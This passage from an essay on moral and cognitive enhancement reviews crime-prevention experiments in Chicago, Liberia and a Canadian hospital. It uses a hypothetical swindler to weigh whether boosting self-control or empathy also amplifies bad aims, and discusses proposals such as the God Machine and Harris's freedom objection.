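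A second experiment, with 2,064 boys in nine schools, found no clear fall in violent-crime arrests. Total arrests were 31% lower, but this difference just missed statistical significance. Heller and colleagues added another year of that experiment in a later version of the paper. They report that taking part reduced total arrests by 28–35% and violent-crime arrests by 45–50% while the programme lasted.

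The third experiment took place in a juvenile detention centre, where staff taught boys to "stop, look and listen". The researchers followed 2,693 admissions for 18 months, and the programme cut returns to the centre by 21%. But the units that used it also rewarded good behaviour and required better-educated staff, so the lessons may not explain the whole reduction.

Heller and colleagues have some evidence that the fall in arrests did not just reflect boys becoming better at handling the police. In the first experiment, arrests for disorderly conduct and disobeying an officer hardly changed. The fall in miscellaneous arrests came mostly from weapons offences, trespassing and vandalism.

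To find out what the programme had changed, the researchers had 493 boys from the second experiment play a game for money. A boy started with $10 and heard over a walkie-talkie that a partner from his school, who didn't exist, was taking $6 of it. He then decided how much to take from the partner. In the simplest version of the game, boys without the programme answered after about 1.1 seconds. The programme increased this response time by an estimated 79%, to roughly two seconds, but made no significant difference to how much the boys took.

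If the programme had made the boys kinder or more forgiving, we would expect them to have taken less. They seem instead to have spent longer choosing the response they wanted, which fits the amplification claim. Retaliating may have been a sensible choice, since they expected to play more rounds. On the street, the extra second presumably kept some of them out of fights they didn't want on reflection. Heller and colleagues estimate that slower decisions could explain about a quarter of the fall in arrests, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true share could be nothing or all of it.

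The boys didn't report having more self-control, and Heller and colleagues found no positive evidence that the programme worked through self-control, persistence, social skills or having an adult to talk to. But only about 40% of the boys in the first experiment had answered the relevant survey, and people who hesitate a second longer may not notice. The programme, which the charity Youth Guidance developed, also teaches core values as well as capacities. These values include integrity and accountability, and a survey about persistence wouldn't show whether those lessons had any effect.

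A member of the detention staff told the researchers that 20% of the residents were criminals who just needed locking up, and that most of the others wouldn't have been there "if I could give them back just ten minutes of their lives". The 20% is one person's guess, but the distinction matters because ten more minutes to think would help a boy who regrets a punch, while a boy who had planned a robbery could use them to improve the plan. In the second experiment, the programme reduced arrests only among boys with no previous arrest for violence, as one would expect if the more violent boys had firmer aims, but in Liberia the most violent men improved most.

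### Thieves and drug sellers in Monrovia

Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017), in *Reducing Crime and Violence*, describe an experiment with 999 men in Monrovia, Liberia. The men were 25 on average, and most sold drugs or stole part-time and often got into fights. A lottery gave about half of them a place in eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise better responses. They met in groups of 20, three times a week for about four hours. The group leaders had been through a similar programme, and most were former street youths or fighters. After the therapy, a second lottery gave about half of all the men $200, roughly three months' wages.

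The researchers combined theft, drug selling, fighting, carrying weapons, arrests, aggression and abuse of partners into a single index. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues went back to the same men a decade later and found 833 of them (*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, 2023). The table compares each group, in standard deviations, with the men who received neither therapy nor cash. Negative figures mean less antisocial behaviour.

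| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After ten years, the effect of therapy with cash was statistically significant (p = 0.019), and the effect of therapy alone narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.059). Men with neither treatment reported 1.8 thefts or robberies in the previous two weeks. Men who had been through therapy reported about one fewer, with or without the cash. Almost all of the 30 scholars who had sent in predictions had expected therapy alone to have no effect by then.

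The improvement came almost entirely from the quarter of the men who had behaved worst at the start. Their scores fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy and 1.25 with both treatments, while the effects on everyone else were close to zero. A history of violence therefore doesn't show that someone has settled aims that more self-control would only help them pursue.

These results rely on what the men said about themselves, because Liberia has no usable crime records. During the one-year survey, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the respondents and found no sign that treated men were hiding more than the others. Deaths provide a measure that doesn't depend on the men's honesty. By the ten-year survey, 103 of the men had died, about a quarter of them violently, and mobs had killed most of those as suspected thieves. If treated men stole much less, fewer of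 them should have died this way. Blattman and colleagues found no such difference, though there were too few violent deaths to detect a modest one.

### Self-control, identity or money?

The Liberian therapy tested more than capacity. It taught the men to manage anger and break large goals into small steps, but it also encouraged them to stop thinking of themselves as criminals and outcasts. They got haircuts, wore shoes instead of sandals, visited banks and supermarkets, and reintroduced themselves to their families. Blattman and colleagues point out that armies and gangs use much the same methods to turn young men into fighters.

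The lessons in patience seem to have lasted better than the new identity. Ten years later, men who had received therapy and cash were about 0.25 standard deviations more patient than untreated men, on a measure based partly on games played for real money. Both therapy groups also scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on self-control. Blattman and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting change in identity and values, which they measured by asking about attitudes to crime, group activities and dress. They add that identity is hard to measure, so the therapy may have changed it in ways their questions missed.

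It is also unclear whether the therapy needed to give the men new values. Its designers assumed that the men already knew crime was wrong and wanted security and respect, but that they thought they couldn't have an ordinary life and that its rules didn't apply to people like them. If so, the therapy mostly made an aim they already had look achievable and taught them the skills to pursue it. Amplifying the men's existing aims would then have reduced crime, because those aims were better than their behaviour.

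Circumstances may have mattered too. Most of the men who received cash put it into petty trade, but most of these businesses failed within a year, often because of robbery, so higher earnings can't explain the lasting effect. The researchers suggest that the money let the men eat, dress decently and practise what they had learned for a few months without going back to stealing. After ten years, however, the difference between therapy with cash and therapy alone was small enough to be due to chance, so the men may not have needed the money.

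Blattman and colleagues considered whether the therapy might make men more effective criminals. They first tried the programme on 100 men and found no sign of harm. In their economic model, self-control makes a man more productive in legal business but not in crime. That assumption is reasonable for Monrovia's pickpockets and street dealers, since petty theft needs little capital and the dealers work for a boss who owns the drugs.

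It is less reasonable for the bosses, who have stock to manage and people to supervise. The recruiters deliberately avoided them. About a third of the men they did approach declined, some because they had legal or illegal business to attend to. The experiment therefore left out many of the criminals who could have made the most use of lessons in planning.

### The hospital at Penetanguishene

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, reported a much worse outcome. A therapeutic community is a unit where patients spend most of their time treating one another through group discussion. This one was in a high-security hospital at Penetanguishene, Ontario. Rice and colleagues matched 176 patients who had spent at least two years there with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal history and offence, almost all of whom had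 gone to prison instead. They followed the men for more than ten years on average.

Among non-psychopathic men, about 22% of those treated committed another violent offence, compared with 39% of those untreated. Among psychopathic men, the rate was higher for those treated, at roughly 78% compared with 55% for those untreated.

Rice and colleagues suggested that both kinds of patient had learned the same skills, such as reading other people's feelings, talking about emotions, behaving with social skill and waiting for rewards, but that the ordinary offenders used them to stay out of trouble while the psychopathic ones used them to manipulate and exploit people. This is the amplification claim, and no other treatment study supports it so directly.

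But this explanation is speculative, because the researchers worked backwards from records and didn't test whether the patients' social skills had improved. It also fits some crimes better than others. Reading people's feelings would help a con man, and it might help a man win a victim's trust before he attacks her, but it would do little for someone who hits a stranger outside a bar. If treatment had mainly produced better manipulators, one might have expected more fraud rather than more violence.

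Rice and colleagues also couldn't assign men to the programme at random. They matched the groups on the three characteristics that best predict reoffending, but the hospital and prison groups may have differed in other ways, such as the severity of the men's mental illness. Time in prison may also have affected the two kinds of offender differently.

The programme, which ran from 1968 to 1978 (Labroots, 2015), was also very unusual. Patients had little choice about taking part and little contact with professional staff. Some of the treatment involved locking small groups of naked men in a windowless room for days, feeding them through tubes in the wall, and giving patients LSD and other drugs. Psychopathic men might have come out angrier or more contemptuous of other people without having learned any useful skill. But that would not explain why the other patients, who went through the same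 ordeal, apparently did better afterwards.

Later studies make it unlikely that treatment generally makes psychopathic people more dangerous. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Violence* (2002) reports on 871 psychiatric patients, of whom 72 were psychopathic. Unlike the Penetanguishene research, it found that psychopathic patients who attended at least seven treatment sessions in ten weeks were less likely to be violent over the next ten weeks than those who attended fewer. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the two groups, but the patients who attended more sessions may still have been more willing to change.

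Caldwell and colleagues (2006) studied 141 young offenders in Wisconsin with marked psychopathic traits. Those treated intensively at a special centre were less than half as likely to commit a violent offence within two years as those who received the usual treatment in custody. The study wasn't randomised either. Labroots describes research from New Zealand suggesting that cognitive therapy may help some psychopathic prisoners stay out of prison.

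These results weaken the case that every psychopathic patient will misuse new skills, but they don't show that raising such a person's capacities is safe if nothing else is done. The Wisconsin staff, for example, rewarded good behaviour every day, so the boys had something to gain from behaving well even if they cared no more about other people than before.

### Crimes too rare to count

Most of the offences in these studies were fights, thefts and other crimes that take little planning. The researchers mostly counted offences without measuring the harm each one did, so a treatment that prevented ten bicycle thefts and made one fraud like Marta's possible would look like a success.

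No study of this size could detect an effect on the rare, planned catastrophes that worry Persson and Savulescu. If one person in a million were willing to cause one, the newer Swedish study of 148,581 people would have about a 14% chance of including any of them. If nobody in the study ever attempted one, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one in 50,000. In a population of eight billion, a rate just below that would still leave about 160,000 people who might try.

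## Ways to enhance capacities without strengthening bad aims

Most of the people in the treatment studies seem to have had better aims than their behaviour suggested, so greater capacity made them less harmful. Marta, the swindler, is a harder case. Philosophers have proposed several ways of raising people's capacities that might keep someone like her from becoming a better swindler. A proposal succeeds only if it does this without giving her new values, because otherwise the enhancer is again deciding what other people should care about.

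### Control over empathy

One idea is to choose capacities that help good aims more than bad ones. In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu observe that more empathy doesn't always make people behave better. Grief counsellors who feel their clients' pain too strongly can become exhausted and do their jobs worse. Empathy also favours single, vivid victims. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in 1984 that a great many people would send money for a six-year-old girl's operation, but few would give if they heard that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax and that slightly more patients would die.

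Earp, Douglas and Savulescu call empathy a first-order moral capacity and recommend improving the second-order capacities that regulate it. Someone with "second-order empathic control" can tell when it is morally desirable to feel empathy or to act on it, and can feel or suppress it accordingly. They compare this to hearing. More sensitive ears would torment someone in a noisy room, so it is better to be able to both pick up faint sounds and tune out loud ones.

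Marta could make good use of an ability to turn empathy up and down, because people with that ability would decide for themselves which feelings are distractions, and she would count pity as one. She would turn her empathy up while the old man tells his story, so that she seems moved, and down while she fills in the withdrawal form.

Knowing when empathy is morally desirable would not be enough to protect the old man, because a person can know that she ought to feel pity, be able to feel it, and decide not to. Marta would also need a disposition to feel pity when she ought to, which is a large part of good character. An enhancer who gave her that disposition would have changed her values. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu could accept this, since their stated goal is to make people morally better.

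Earp, Douglas and Savulescu also suggest that drugs could assist moral learning. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had written that someone who reads Tolstoy learns reasons to be less judgmental, while someone who takes a pill has merely changed her feelings. They ask about someone who reads Tolstoy *while* taking a pill that makes his moral lessons clearer or more compelling. They compare this to ceremonies in the Amazon where people drink a hallucinogenic brew to help them appreciate a shaman's teachings.

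A pill that made Tolstoy more compelling to readers might well help, but the moral lessons would come from Tolstoy. The pill would presumably make a racist pamphlet more compelling too, so whoever chose the reading would also choose which values the pill promoted.

### Six capacities for judging well

Indirect enhancement, as Schaefer proposed it, improves people's reasoning and strength of will but lets them decide what is right. *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2016) develops the part of this proposal about moral judgment. It starts from a 1951 paper in which John Rawls described "competent judges" by their abilities, without mentioning which principles they accept. Its revised list has six capacities. The last column of the table adds what Marta, the swindler, might do with each.

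| Capacity | What it involves | Possible use in a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Logical competence | Drawing valid inferences and spotting contradictions | Keeping her lies consistent |
| Conceptual understanding | Being clear about what moral ideas mean, how much they matter and what they apply to | Talking convincingly about what neighbours owe each other |
| Empirical competence | Remembering and weighing non-moral facts | Learning how the bank checks withdrawals |
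| Openness to revision | Being willing to change one's moral views for good reasons | Probably none |
| Empathetic understanding | Imagining what someone else is going through | Noticing when he is lonely enough to sign |
| Bias avoidance | Keeping irrelevant factors out of moral judgments | Depends on what counts as irrelevant |

Schaefer and Savulescu mainly have judges, jurors, politicians and ethics committees in mind. They claim only that people with these capacities are more likely to reach correct moral judgments, which seems right for a conscientious juror. When she is deciding whether to punish a senator for taking a bribe, it helps to remember what the witnesses said and to notice if she is excusing a politician she likes.

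They leave out reducing weakness of will because it concerns action rather than judgment, though they think it could be a useful supplement. Even if the enhancement succeeded completely, then, Marta would only come to judge correctly that robbing the old man is wrong. If she already knew that and didn't care, the enhancement would only improve her memory and imagination.

Rawls had asked for "sympathetic knowledge", but Schaefer and Savulescu choose empathy, the understanding of what another person experiences, because it is more neutral. They point out that sympathy usually includes a desire to relieve suffering, which presupposes a moral view. But the neutrality of empathy also makes it useful to a torturer, who needs to know what hurts. Increasing sympathy would hinder the torturer, but it would also give people a moral motive.

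Bias raises the same difficulty. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as considering factors irrelevant to a moral judgment, as racists do with race, and they admit that this requires a view about what is relevant. They reply that the judgments themselves remain open, and a judge who ignores race does still have to decide how long a sentence should be. But reducing bias in this sense counters racism only because the definition rules out the racist's reasons.

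They also offer a more neutral definition, under which something counts as a bias only if the person herself considers it irrelevant. A racist who really believes that race matters morally would then have no bias to remove. They think such racists are fairly rare today and that most racism is unintentional. This is reassuring about juries, but less so about crimes in which a few people do most of the harm.

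The neutral definition can also backfire. An inquisitor who believes that heretics should burn may regard his pity for them as a bias, and training him to disregard whatever he considers irrelevant would help him ignore it. Openness would not necessarily stop him either. Schaefer and Savulescu allow that followers of a dogmatic religion can be open-minded if they have considered the objections and judged that they fail, so an inquisitor who had read his critics carefully would count as open-minded. Better empirical judgment might stop him if he burns heretics because he thinks they spread plague, but probably nothing on the list would if he thinks God demands it.

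Schaefer and Savulescu call this worry "garbage in, garbage out" and illustrate it with Huckleberry Finn, who might have turned Jim in if he had reasoned better from his principles. They answer that improving Huck's other capacities would have helped Jim, because the case for slavery rested partly on false beliefs about black people and Huck would have better understood what Jim stood to suffer. That is plausible for Huck, who was already fond of Jim.

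They add that removing contradictions is an improvement even if people are as likely to keep the wrong belief as the right one, since a contradictory set of beliefs must contain a mistake. But suppose the inquisitor believes that all heretics should burn, that his brother is a heretic, and that his brother should not burn. He can become consistent by giving up any of the three. Giving up the first would spare every heretic in the district, but giving up the last would lead to his brother's death. The training might be worth the risk if he were equally likely to give up each belief, but a fanatic usually gives up his principles last.

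There seems to be a dilemma here, because capacities that more reliably favour good conduct also seem less neutral. Empathy and the neutral kind of bias avoidance require little moral content, but they can help wicked people too. Sympathy and a correct view of what is relevant are safer because they contain more moral content.

A capacity might partly escape this dilemma if the people who lack it mostly have decent aims, as with the boys in Chicago who learned to pause before retaliating. Many people who lash out regret it, while a careful fraudster already pauses and would gain little from the lessons. Nobody has to define pausing in moral terms for this to work. But this is only a tendency. Marta used to lose her temper and ask for money too early, so the lessons would have helped her as much as any of the boys.

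### Less selfish, less greedy, less angry

An enhancer could weaken the motives that compete with good ones instead of strengthening the good ones. Ahlskog would reduce self-interest first and raise cognitive capacity afterwards, so that people use less of the extra capacity for themselves. In his model, if someone with weights of 6, 3 and 1 cared half as much about herself, she would give strangers about thirty-two minutes of her ten hours instead of thirteen.

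He thinks people become less self-interested when they feel less separate from the rest of the world. In experiments he cites, awe at things like grand scenery diminished people's sense of self and made them more helpful. He also cites studies of psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms. Volunteers who took it in supervised, supportive sessions showed changes that lasted at least fourteen months, including more altruism and less judgmental attitudes. Offenders who had used psychedelic drugs reoffended less than other offenders.

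Those offenders chose to take the drugs, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The supportive sessions may explain some of the volunteers' improvement. At Penetanguishene, staff gave psychopathic patients LSD in dreadful conditions, and the programme didn't make them less violent.

Weaker self-interest might stop Marta if she wants the money for herself, but it might encourage her if she wants it for her sister, because she would worry less about going to prison. Laws deter people largely because people want to avoid punishment. The man who plans to poison a city's water to avenge his people already cares little about his own safety, and a treatment that made him care even less would remove one of the few things that might deter him. Ahlskog's proposal doesn't cover people with no concern for others, but this man may be devoted to his friends and family, so it isn't obvious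 that the proposal would exclude him.

This proposal, too, would change a person's values, since how much she cares about herself is one of them. It may also be bad for her. Ahlskog points out that cognitive enhancement usually benefits the person who gets it, while a loss of self-interest may benefit only other people and could lead to self-sacrifice in extreme cases. The most selfish people would therefore have the least reason to volunteer.

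Persson and Savulescu consider weakening more specific drives, such as the strong desires behind the seven deadly sins (gluttony, greed, lust, envy, wrath, pride and sloth), which they suggest evolution gave us. These desires can keep people from acting altruistically and justly, so Persson and Savulescu think that curbing them could count as moral enhancement in the same wider sense as boosting courage.

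The effect of curing Marta of these sins would depend on the sin. Greed may be the reason she wants the savings, so a drug that removed it might end the fraud. Sloth and wrath used to hinder the fraud by keeping her in bed on Sundays and making her snap at the old man. A drug that cured those would remove the obstacles to the fraud, as her training did. Curbing a drive protects other people if the drive is the source of a bad aim, but endangers them if the drive only interferes with one. The enhancer has to know Marta's aims to tell which it does.

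In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu give an example of a bad aim that comes from a drive. Hormonal drugs can lower the sex drive of paedophiles and so reduce the risk that they will abuse children. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes the evidence as inconclusive, though the drugs are thought to reduce reoffending among some sex offenders. If the drugs work, they do so by weakening a desire, so they aren't a form of capacity enhancement.

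Other drives would be harder to target. Harris argues that decent people need some strong aversions, such as an aversion to someone who tortures their loved ones, and he doubts that any drug could weaken only the bad ones. Persson and Savulescu agree that some anger is useful if it is proportionate and directed at people who deserve it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks it is safer to repair a particular defect, such as a psychopath's lack of empathy, than to raise someone above the normal range, which would require adjusting several dispositions at once. Douglas answers that psychiatrists already use imprecise drugs to treat subtle problems, and that people could try moral enhancers with similar caution, ready to stop if something went wrong.

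### Moral enhancement as an entry requirement

An enhancer could also insist that people become morally better before or while they become more capable. Persson and Savulescu favour pursuing both together.

Giving someone moral enhancement along with greater self-control may not be enough to keep the self-control from serving bad aims. Suppose Marta takes one drug that strengthens her pity and another that strengthens her self-control. If she has already decided to commit fraud, the second drug will help her ignore the pity, just as self-control can help a torturer ignore his. The moral enhancement has to change her decision, not only her feelings, and preferably before her self-control improves.

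Gordon and Ragonese propose a two-stage schedule. They want to take the danger of catastrophe seriously, limit the harm from delaying cognitive enhancement, and avoid delaying moral enhancement. In the first stage, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would get new cognitive enhancers, and they would have to pass a psychological screening. The second stage would begin once a safe and effective moral enhancement existed. It would be available to everyone but voluntary, and only people who had taken it could get cognitive enhancement.

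One objection is that a researcher might be evil. Gordon and Ragonese reply that a small, carefully selected group is very unlikely to include anyone who wants to destroy humanity. If one person in a million wants to, a random group of 500 has only a 0.05% chance of including one. Screening should reduce this chance further, though a patient liar might know what the psychologists wanted to hear. Gordon and Ragonese don't expect the screening to exclude people with ordinary moral flaws, so someone like Marta could get through. They accept that some researchers might use their increased intelligence for things like financial corruption.

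Another objection is that the enhancers might leak to the general public. Gordon and Ragonese concede this but argue that failing to develop moral enhancement would be riskier. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the research succeeds. A leaked drug could start helping dangerous people within days, but the first stage might last decades, or forever if nobody found a moral enhancement that worked.

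If the second stage arrived, it would protect people partly by deterring swindlers from seeking enhancement. Someone determined to rob an old man has a reason to refuse a treatment that would make her stop wanting to, much as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy fighting. If Marta refused, she wouldn't get the cognitive enhancement either, so the rule would help to protect the widower whatever she chose. Gordon and Ragonese also expect the prospect of cognitive enhancement to attract people who would not otherwise have sought moral enhancement.

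This rule changes the values of everyone who accepts the extra capacity, so it doesn't enhance capacity alone. But people can keep their values by going without it.

Some dangerous people would gladly volunteer for moral enhancement. The inquisitor and the man who wants to poison a city both believe that justice is on their side, and a treatment that strengthened their sense of justice without correcting their beliefs would still qualify them for cognitive enhancement. Marta might take a moral enhancer just long enough to qualify and then stop. The rule also doesn't stop dangerous people from using honest researchers' discoveries.

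Some people would want to become less moral. A businessman who took a drug to suppress his altruism, for example, might win contracts from more scrupulous rivals. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that one person's enhancement can put pressure on competitors to follow, so his rivals might feel pressure to become ruthless too. Banning such drugs might drive their users underground.

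A requirement to improve people's values before enhancing their capacities would be especially hard to apply to armed forces. The US Air Force has approved modafinil, a drug that may help people function without sleep, for pilots whose work includes harming the enemy. Few air forces would agree to make their pilots more compassionate first, particularly if the enemy's air force had not done the same.

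### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson have also imagined a way to prevent atrocities without improving anyone's character. Their God Machine is a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to do anything morally atrocious. It does not intervene when people choose to act morally.

Suppose everyone in a town became cleverer and more self-controlled while the machine watched over them. If someone was about to decide to release a virus, the machine would prevent the decision. The extra ability would therefore not help anyone act on the worst aims, which none of the other proposals can guarantee. The widower would be less secure, because it isn't clear that emptying his bank account is atrocious enough for the machine to intervene.

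*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) points out that restricting what people can do may leave their immoral motives unchanged. Such a restriction would therefore not be moral enhancement by Douglas's definition, which requires better motives. This is an advantage for an enhancer who wants to leave values alone. But the hypothetical God Machine is more intrusive than a locked door, since it stops people while they are still deciding what to do.

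Somebody would also have to tell the machine which acts are atrocious, so the moral content that the enhancer kept out of Marta's training would be in the machine instead. In Huckleberry Finn's society, respectable people might have programmed it to stop anyone from helping a slave escape.

### The freedom to fall

Harris objects to measures that make wrongdoing impossible. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humankind "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He would not want to give up freedom even for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice. In a later paper, Harris asks whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it took away the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

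Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement leaves freedom intact whatever the truth about free will. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their actions, enhancement would make them act on their moral reasons more often, as very good people do now. Very good people aren't less free than others. If freedom instead requires decisions that prior causes don't fully determine, no enhancement could fully control people's decisions, so they would still be free.

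The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second half assumes that enhancement couldn't make people's decisions more determined. If a drug cut someone's chance of giving in to temptation from 50% to 1%, she would seem to have less of this kind of freedom.

The reply defends drugs that improve people's motives, whereas the God Machine stops people from acting on the motives they have. Persson and Savulescu argue that the machine would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies taking away the rest. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014) quotes their comparison with the law. The law already forbids serious crimes, so the machine would only make impossible what people weren't free to do anyway. The review also quotes David DeGrazia's warning against exaggerating the value of freedom, because moral behaviour is also extremely important,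 regardless of how free it is.

The comparison with the law misses a difference that Harris cares about. A law gives people reasons not to do something but leaves them able to do it. That ability matters when the law is wrong, as it was when people broke it to hide runaway slaves.

But if the machine stopped only real atrocities, only people about to commit one would lose a choice, and it is hard to see what would be so bad about that. Most of us would stop a murder in the street without worrying much about the murderer's freedom. People could also still be virtuous. Marta has never wanted to rob her neighbour, so the machine would never interfere with her, and she would deserve as much credit for her visits as before.

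Douglas compares Harris's view to a well-known argument that God allows evil because the freedom to do evil is worth more than the harm it causes. Anyone who finds that hard to believe about mass murder has a reason to doubt Harris's view too. Douglas also argues that some enhancements needn't restrict freedom, such as those that reduce the biases in someone's reasoning or her temptation to act against her own judgment.

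### Who controls the machine?

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates people even if it never stops anybody, because the techniques it uses to prevent atrocities could also control their other motives. He compares this to Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose benevolent master never interferes with him. The slave can do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time.

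This objection is stronger than Harris's because it also applies to the helpful Marta. A designer might try to meet it by building a machine that nobody could reprogram, which would limit people without ruling over them, much as a mountain range does. But nobody could correct its mistakes either, and a machine built in Huck's time might still be protecting slavery. If people can correct the machine, the wrong people might take control of it.

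Sparrow accepts that people may restrict themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. He thinks that at worst an earlier self would be tyrannising a later one. A man who fears his own temper might sensibly ask for such a restraint, but someone who wants to commit a crime has no reason to.

Persson and Savulescu acknowledge a "bootstrapping" problem, in that morally imperfect people would have to carry out moral enhancement. They accept the risk because they think doing without it is more dangerous, and they expect the technique to become safer as people improve. They also think imposing moral enhancement without consent could sometimes be right, particularly for children.

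Sparrow replies that it would be easier for an authoritarian government to make people docile than to make them good. He also expects dictators to cite a bogus science of moral enhancement as proof that they deserve to rule. He thinks a country with institutions strong enough to prevent such abuses would probably not need moral enhancement. He may be right about war and climate change, which depend heavily on politics, but even a very well-governed country could contain one person who wants to release a virus.

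Ordinary safeguards avoid many of these difficulties. Suppose the widower's bank required a second signature for large withdrawals. Marta's training would still make her a more patient visitor, but she couldn't empty the account on her own. The bank wouldn't have to know what she wanted or change her, and it would gain no power over the rest of her life. Her training could then remain capacity-only, because the bank's rule would restrain her from outside. The rule does rest on a moral position, that the money belongs to the widower, but nobody has to make Marta agree with it.

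The training also makes Marta better at getting around safeguards. After a few more months of Sundays, she might persuade the old man to name her as the second signatory. The bank would therefore have to keep improving its checks as people like her became more capable.
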